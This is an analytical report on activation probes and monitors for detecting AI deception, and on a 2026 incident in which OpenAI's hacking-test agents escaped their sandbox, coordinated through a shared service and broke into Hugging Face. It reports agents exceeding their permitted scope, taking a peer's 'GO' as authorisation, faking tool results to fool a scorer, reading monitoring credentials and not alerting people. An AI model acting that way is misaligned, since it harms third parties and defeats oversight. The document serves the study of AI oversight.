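|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | GPT-OSS 20B | 51.5% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Is a tool needed? | Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| How risky is the call? | GPT-OSS 20B | 88.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| How risky is the call? | Gemma 3 27B | 86.7% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

The risk probes look better than the tool-need probes, but nearly nine in ten calls were low risk, so the probes were less than two percentage points more accurate than always guessing "low". They are a little more useful than that margin suggests, since they recognised about 70% of the high-risk calls, all of which that guess would miss. The plain probes did better than the sparse features on every measure in this test, but Tatsat and Shater still prefer the sparse features because an auditor can look up which ones triggered a warning.

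The tool-need probe can also detect when a model skips a tool it needs, which a log of tool calls can't show. It flagged about 75% of these omissions in GPT-OSS. If an invoice agent reported payments as matched without opening the accounting system, the log would contain no suspicious call to review, but this kind of probe might catch the omission.

Neither probe detects intent. The risk labels came from keywords in the tools' names, so searching counted as low risk and sending email or deleting an account as high. Even a perfect risk probe would therefore give the upload the same rating whether it was a backup, a response to a planted instruction or a workaround. Software could get much the same rating by looking up the tool's name before the harness ran the call.

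The risk probes' ratings also transferred poorly to a second benchmark with different tools, where they agreed with the labels only 44–53% of the time. In one share-trading episode, the probe rated every step high risk, including one that only looked up account details.

### Probes for deception

Researchers have come closer to judging intent with probes meant to detect lies. These probes usually target statements the model believes to be false, because those are easier to define than an aim to mislead.

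The UK AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* describes early tests on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. The researchers told two Llama models to sandbag. On simple tasks, probes worked extremely well on the 8-billion-parameter model, while a monitor that read only the outputs did poorly. Both methods got worse on the 70-billion-parameter model, even on simple tasks. They also did worse on a multi-step coding exercise, partly because the probe confused sandbagging with honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, the detailed write-up, says the decline surprised the team.

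Later studies suggest that model size wasn't the underlying cause. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70–80% accuracy on those above 7 billion. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models and found that all four improved as the models became more capable. It also found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model has a limited ability to report on itself, which may help explain the earlier result.

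Those models had been instructed to lie. To test lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to have a secret and deny it. One model's secret was that its user was a woman. It used the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but when asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. A standard deception probe scored 0.85 on lies the models were instructed to tell, but 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell. A probe that read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie in the last message?" dropped from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm that the models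 held the secret beliefs.

A probe's threshold needs as much scrutiny as the probe itself. Cooney and colleagues re-ran an influential probe from the AI safety group Apollo Research that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. They found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%.

AUROC, a common summary score, hides this problem. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad example higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents reached an AUROC of 97.9%. But it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at one that flagged 1%.

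Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompts used to generate the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or the amount of data. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised performance much more than searching for one good general probe, though the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. These findings support building a probe for a specific threat, such as an agent that hides an unauthorised upload, rather than a universal lie detector.

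Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) takes this narrower approach. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. The workaround is a related kind of shortcut, but a model trying to cheat a test may differ internally from one that treats its way past a file limit as sensible. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

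### Whether probes add anything to the text

A sceptic could say that reading a model's activations only recovers what a competent reader would find in the transcript, since the activations come from processing text that a monitor can also read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) states that access to a model's internals can help only with claims that the transcript doesn't already settle. For example, if the user plainly asked for a backup, a monitor can find the request in the transcript without a probe.

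A lie-detection contest in July 2026 partly supports the sceptic. The research group EleutherAI entered a text-only method and one that could also use the models' internals. The text-only method had a small language model answer each question itself, list the factual claims in the suspect model's reply and judge whether any was false. It scored an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised this to 0.945.

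Even that small gain came only partly from a probe. The main addition was the suspect model's own probability of answering "no" when asked whether its reply was honest. The probe contributed only when a transcript included tool use and the small model found no factual claims to check. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI tested also rated honest answers as significantly more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

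The contest favored text monitors, because a small model can often spot a false claim. EleutherAI acknowledges that a monitor could catch many of the lies by checking facts, without understanding anyone's goals. Fact-checking would help much less with the invoice agent, which might write only "Reconciliation complete".

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on agents. The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a knowing falsehood. Some of the probes combined information from many tokens and layers. The test agents had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each tool call, the researchers added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and measured how the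 probe's score changed. This method detects a harmful action indirectly, by checking whether the model seems to treat the denial as a lie.

On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. With the largest Qwen model as the agent, one probe caught 25–28 percentage points more of the harmful steps at that rate than a monitor using Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model.

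This is good evidence that probes can outperform a monitor that sees only actions, but it doesn't show that they detect information absent from all text. The text monitors received neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the agent's activations could carry information from both. A company usually has its own system prompt and could give it to a monitor. But detecting the hidden instruction alone wouldn't have been enough to do well on the test, which counted as harmless any steps the agent took before starting the hidden task. Hollinsworth and colleagues left several of the strongest commercial models out of their main comparison because the providers blocked too many of the requests.

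Their most direct answer to the sceptic uses two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader has no basis for telling them apart. The probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%.

Results across all eight models with hidden goals were more mixed, from 63% to 99.7%. A simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8%. It compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had answered truthfully. Output probabilities therefore contain some of the information missing from the text, and a provider could share them without sharing the activations.

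A probe can also miss a goal that isn't active, as the last of the eight models shows. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. In conversations with business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials. When the system prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. One interpretation is that, with free-plan users, the model didn't believe it had the goal.

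That limitation matters for the three uploads. If the upload was a backup, the agent is telling the truth when it says "I did nothing the user didn't ask for". If it was a workaround, the agent might sincerely regard it as part of the reconciliation, so it wouldn't be lying if it gave the same answer. The same could be true if it mistook the planted line for a real instruction. The probe is most likely to help when the agent recognises that it has exceeded its instructions and hides it.

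### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer methods are meant to describe a model's activations in ordinary language, which could reveal goals that nobody thought to look for.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), oracles recovered 21% of the secret words that test models were hiding, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. A later study found that oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model, which an investigator may not have for a model they suspect.

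*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training two models together. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activations. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

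A description can contain false details and still produce an accurate reconstruction, because the training doesn't reward ruling out false alternatives. Denamganaï tested one released pair of models by having the second model judge which of two descriptions better fitted a set of activations. It chose the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly 60.2% of the time. With only 35 such comparisons, that isn't clearly better than chance.

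Judging intent depends on this kind of distinction. "The agent is uploading a file because of the user's request" and "The agent is uploading a file because of instructions in an invoice" differ by one claim. The false claims in the test were also about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's plans because there is no agreed way to know which are true. For now, such descriptions are better for suggesting what to investigate than for settling why an agent acted. An investigator could follow them up by re-running the agent without the suspected cause.

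### Probes in production

Plain probes are already in commercial use, including in the two-stage classifier that Anthropic built to block weapons questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Long prompts were the biggest obstacle. An ordinary linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. If a short request for an attack sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code, it barely changes the average, and in such tests the probe missed 99% of attacks. Scoring the prompt by its most suspicious token avoids this problem but can cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more tokens that could wrongly score high. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

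The design the researchers selected averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. It did worse on attacks that another model had disguised as stories, missing 42% of them, while a monitor using Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a slightly lower overall error, although the difference in error is within the uncertainty. These results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. But those probes classify what a user is asking for, and wouldn't reveal whether an agent was following that user's instructions or instructions in an invoice.

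OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar sequence for monitoring the company's own models. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, with each stage using more computing power than the last. The investigators examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

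OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a detection system whose stages are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

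Checking every token makes the first stage's error rate very important. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens in a run, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 token in 100,000 will produce one false alarm per run on average. Later stages can dismiss it, but each investigation uses computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that the whole system added roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. The investigators probably use most of that, since probes need so little. OpenAI gave no error rates with this estimate, so outsiders can't tell how well the system detects problems in return for the extra computing.

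The system also doesn't rely on activations to explain an action. A classifier might flag the invoice agent's upload first, but investigators would then look in the transcript for the planted line or the size error.

### Who can read the activations

Companies that use closed models can't run any of these methods, because only the provider has the activations. They depend on whatever probes the provider builds, and they usually don't know the probes' thresholds or how often the probes miss.

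*AgentDecept* could not read the activations of Google's Gemini, so it replayed the agents' transcripts through an open-weight model whose activations it could read. This is a practical way to find suspicious text. But the activations show how the second model processed the transcript, so they can't reveal a reason that Gemini had but never expressed. The sceptic's objection applies in full here, because the probe has only the text to work from.

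A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can read its activations and choose a probe that suits the company's rules. It can start with the training data and probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues have released, and the description models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released for popular open models. It also needs software that exposes the activations, and staff who can retrain and test the probe whenever the model changes. Renting the same model through another firm's API may not be enough, because the API may return only text.

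## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, layer by layer

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in an assigned program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many left messages for each other in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for test answers and clues about the scoring. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. No person had directed the attack. An internal research model drove most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

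The incident left records at almost every layer, but the people who received one record usually lacked the others.

### What people saw and what they concluded

| Date | Source of the signal | What it showed | What people concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team's own observation | An agent using a message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Not reported; the leaders handling the July outage still didn't know about the board |
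| 27 June | Security monitoring tool | A port sweep (a search for reachable services) inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Outage, then an alert | Artifactory overloaded, with an unauthorised administrator account on it | Someone had compromised Artifactory; OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
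| 16 July | Hugging Face's security records | Thousands of actions by an autonomous AI system | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an attacker it could not identify |
| 19 July | Security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related API calls involving Artifactory | Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies' records, compared | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | The two companies were investigating the same incident |

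OpenAI's three alerts came from ordinary security and reliability monitoring. Each detected something real, but none showed what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts between 5 and 19 July, when agents set up a new message board, regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face.

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then reached it through Artifactory, which had permission to fetch packages from outside. A firewall log would probably have shown the agent's requests as coming from Artifactory, and a package service contacting the internet looks normal.

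### The alert that staff explained away

The port-sweep alert came the day after agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Responders investigated and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network.

OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue. One plausible reason is that probing a network is normal in a hacking exercise, so tracing the sweep to ExploitGym seemed to explain it. But the exercise allowed each agent to attack only one program, not the research network, and it didn't allow agents to message each other. After tracing the activity to the test, the responders still needed to compare it with what the test allowed.

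A week later, the outage led to a more serious response from OpenAI, which took Artifactory offline, removed the shared credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. This closed one route out, but the agents in the next round of tests still had a shared service and tasks they couldn't solve, and by 8 July they had found another route.

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. Those leaders evidently hadn't heard from the team that noticed a board in late May either.

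Responders reacted faster to the alert on 19 July, which arrived at 12:03 UTC, but they didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included sensor credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the sensors meant to catch it.

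### Hugging Face's half of the evidence

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without access to the agents' prompts or reasoning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separates real signals from noise in the company's security records, and that a combination of signals exposed the break-in. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

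Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They reconstructed the sequence, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. In a later account quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face said that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", among other things.

Hugging Face first sent the attack records to leading commercial models for analysis. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, a familiar problem with model providers' cybersecurity classifiers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

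Hugging Face could infer from these records that an autonomous system was attacking it, but not who ran the system or which model powered it. Its disclosure gave no motive for the attack. OpenAI had the agents' complete reasoning but didn't know that they had attacked anyone outside the company. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

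OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the answer for days before they made the connection, partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. Its investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

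### What the agents wrote

The agents' reasoning contained much of what the security alerts lacked. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent notes that it is attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, writes "This is arguably unauthorized", and carries on to get a solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes another agent that recognised the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

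A third agent hesitated because its task covered the assigned target but not Hugging Face. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorisation. Nobody with authority over Hugging Face's systems, or over the test, had approved anything.

So someone reading this reasoning could have settled the question of permission. The reasoning also showed differences between agents on the same message board. Some read about the attack and refused to join, and one of them called it "clearly unethical". But when Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts, they found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had tried to.

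The agents' goal in the attack was harder to establish than their lack of permission. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded five weeks later that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out any task's flag without hacking the assigned program. They held back because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this, so the agents didn't need the information they broke into another company to get.

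The investigators had a language model classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled around 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly interested in answers or other agents' transcripts. These shares are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and the two motives overlap. If the agents were after the scorer, moving the test answers somewhere safer would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

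The agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion as their reasoning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is what we would expect if the agents wanted to pass and had run out of permitted ways to do it. It isn't proof, because agents with hard exercises also tended to work for longer and so had more time to find the board.

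Signs had also appeared in the reasoning before the July tests. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned the model a reward.

### Two monitors tested after the fact

OpenAI was already using its reasoning monitor on most of its internal coding agents, but it ran neither that monitor nor its tool-call reviewer on these evaluations. It has since tested both on the records of the incident.

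The reviewer, called auto-review, checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. An agent takes many dangerous actions in an attack like this, so if the result holds, very few agents would have gone unflagged.

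But OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, how it decided which actions were dangerous, or how often the reviewer flagged harmless ones. The runs all came from the incident, so the result gives little idea of how often auto-review would interrupt an agent that kept to its exercise. False alarms are a particular concern in a hacking test, because the assigned work looks like an attack. OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test, and it found that they would have flagged ExploitGym work itself as unsafe. They could therefore have prevented the incident only by blocking the test as a whole.

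The second claim is stronger. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a different incident. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to make its monitoring better at catching these types of behaviour. It doesn't explain how many of those improvements are in its current monitor. A fairer test would use the monitor as it was in early July, but OpenAI gives no result for that.

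"More than a day" is also vague about timing. Agents were running code in another outside system, an application set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal, about 44 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. A page 40 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have fitted OpenAI's claim but come too late to protect the Modal customer.

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for this monitor either. During the incident itself, a moderate rate might have been tolerable because misbehaviour was so common. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 used the message board. If the total was 30,000, 1 agent in 25 used it. A monitor that caught 90% of those agents and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have raised 1,080 correct alerts and 288 false ones, so nearly four in five alerts would have been correct. In an ordinary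 week, if 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 in 112 of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. After weeks of mostly false alerts, staff might well have treated the July page as they treated the port sweep.

No outsider has confirmed either claim, at least in the investigation that OpenAI invited. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

### Six days with the transcripts

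Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could redact anything not already public. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

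The investigators' conclusions depended heavily on which records they had. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly everything, and the investigators discovered that agents had faked some of the tool results in their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

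Wijk and colleagues tested whether the final set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 and probably identified the writer of six more. This is a good check because the messages and the transcripts came from different systems, so comparing them would reveal a gap in either one.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using what they estimated was roughly $400,000 in free API credits. The same model had driven about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

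The analysis agents also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which affected how they judged intent. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it sound like routine diagnostics. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from fellow intruders on the message board. Both analysis agents made these errors even though they could see the agent's reasoning and actions.

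Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one. They also say they couldn't have done the work in the time they had without the model, which seems right.

### Intact logs with false contents

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they put considerable effort into falsifying them. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of the detected cases were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some obvious cases and a careful fake would be harder to spot.

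OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. This seems to contradict the 96 transcripts, but both could be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered the log itself. The harness would then have recorded, unchanged, a result that was already false when it arrived, so the log would be wrong about what the machine had done. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't specify which logs it means or mention the 96 cases.

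Altering existing records was harder for the agents than faking new ones. Some agents deleted or edited log files they could reach, often while acknowledging that the scorer would use a different copy. The investigators found no agent that had changed its stored transcript by 13 July, though they couldn't rule it out. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the investigators received no transcripts from those last days.

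For the events up to 13 July, the transcripts still look trustworthy on the main points. They recorded the steps agents took to prepare a fake, and the agents discussed the faking openly in their reasoning. A search found no agents trying to disguise their reasoning. The written reasoning was more reliable than some of the tool results beside it, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

That may have depended on the agents' mistaken belief about the automated scorer, which they seemed to assume would read their actions but not their reasoning. They were mostly trying to fool the scorer, and only rarely people. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might have written it differently.

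A second record of what the machine ran would expose this kind of fake, as long as the agent couldn't tamper with that record too. The agents had broken out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, so they could have reached a sensor there. A sensor on the host underneath would have been safer, at least until 19 July, when agents also gained control of a host.

### Failures to see, to interpret and to share

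The clearest monitoring failure was that no monitor read the agents' reasoning during the July evaluations, although OpenAI stored it. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers that block hacking, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, which wouldn't have lowered any agent's score.

Two employees had apparently pointed out the gap. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage from a September New York Times report that they had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible, and that OpenAI added no security measures. The newspaper had seen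 some of the messages.

By 27 June, staff had found the message board but failed to interpret it, and they judged that the run could continue. The response on 5 July was partly the same kind of failure. Responders correctly identified a compromised service, but repairing it didn't address why agents in a test had attacked it.

OpenAI failed to share information internally on 5 July, when news of the board didn't reach the people in charge. The delay between the companies was more excusable, because Hugging Face couldn't have known whom to ask and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had got outside its systems.

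Outsiders can't easily judge the decisions OpenAI's staff made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. Wijk and colleagues supplied some of the models' reasoning, although OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts. Nobody has supplied the employees' reasoning. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the new details scary but the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

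Better sensors alone probably wouldn't have prevented the breach. Three signals came before 11 July, and OpenAI's only substantial response was to fix the software flaw behind one of them.

### What OpenAI changed

On the network, OpenAI is limiting its research systems to a short list of approved outside destinations. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the open internet directly or through another service, which is how the agents got out in July. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, so breaking out of one sandbox shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also checks approved connections for intrusions, data leaving the company and unusual traffic volumes.

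At the machine level, untrusted code from models must now run inside virtual machines. OpenAI is adding decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them, and sensors on the hosts to detect programs that gain privileges they shouldn't have. It also plans to have its own models test these defences regularly.

In the largest change, OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI has also connected these monitors to automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model takes dangerous or unwanted actions.

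OpenAI is writing rules to address the failures of interpretation and sharing. They cover which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. The behaviours include unauthorised coordination between agents. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, they would be expected to pause it unless they could show that the alarm was false. That rule would apply only if someone had classed a port sweep during a hacking test as severe.
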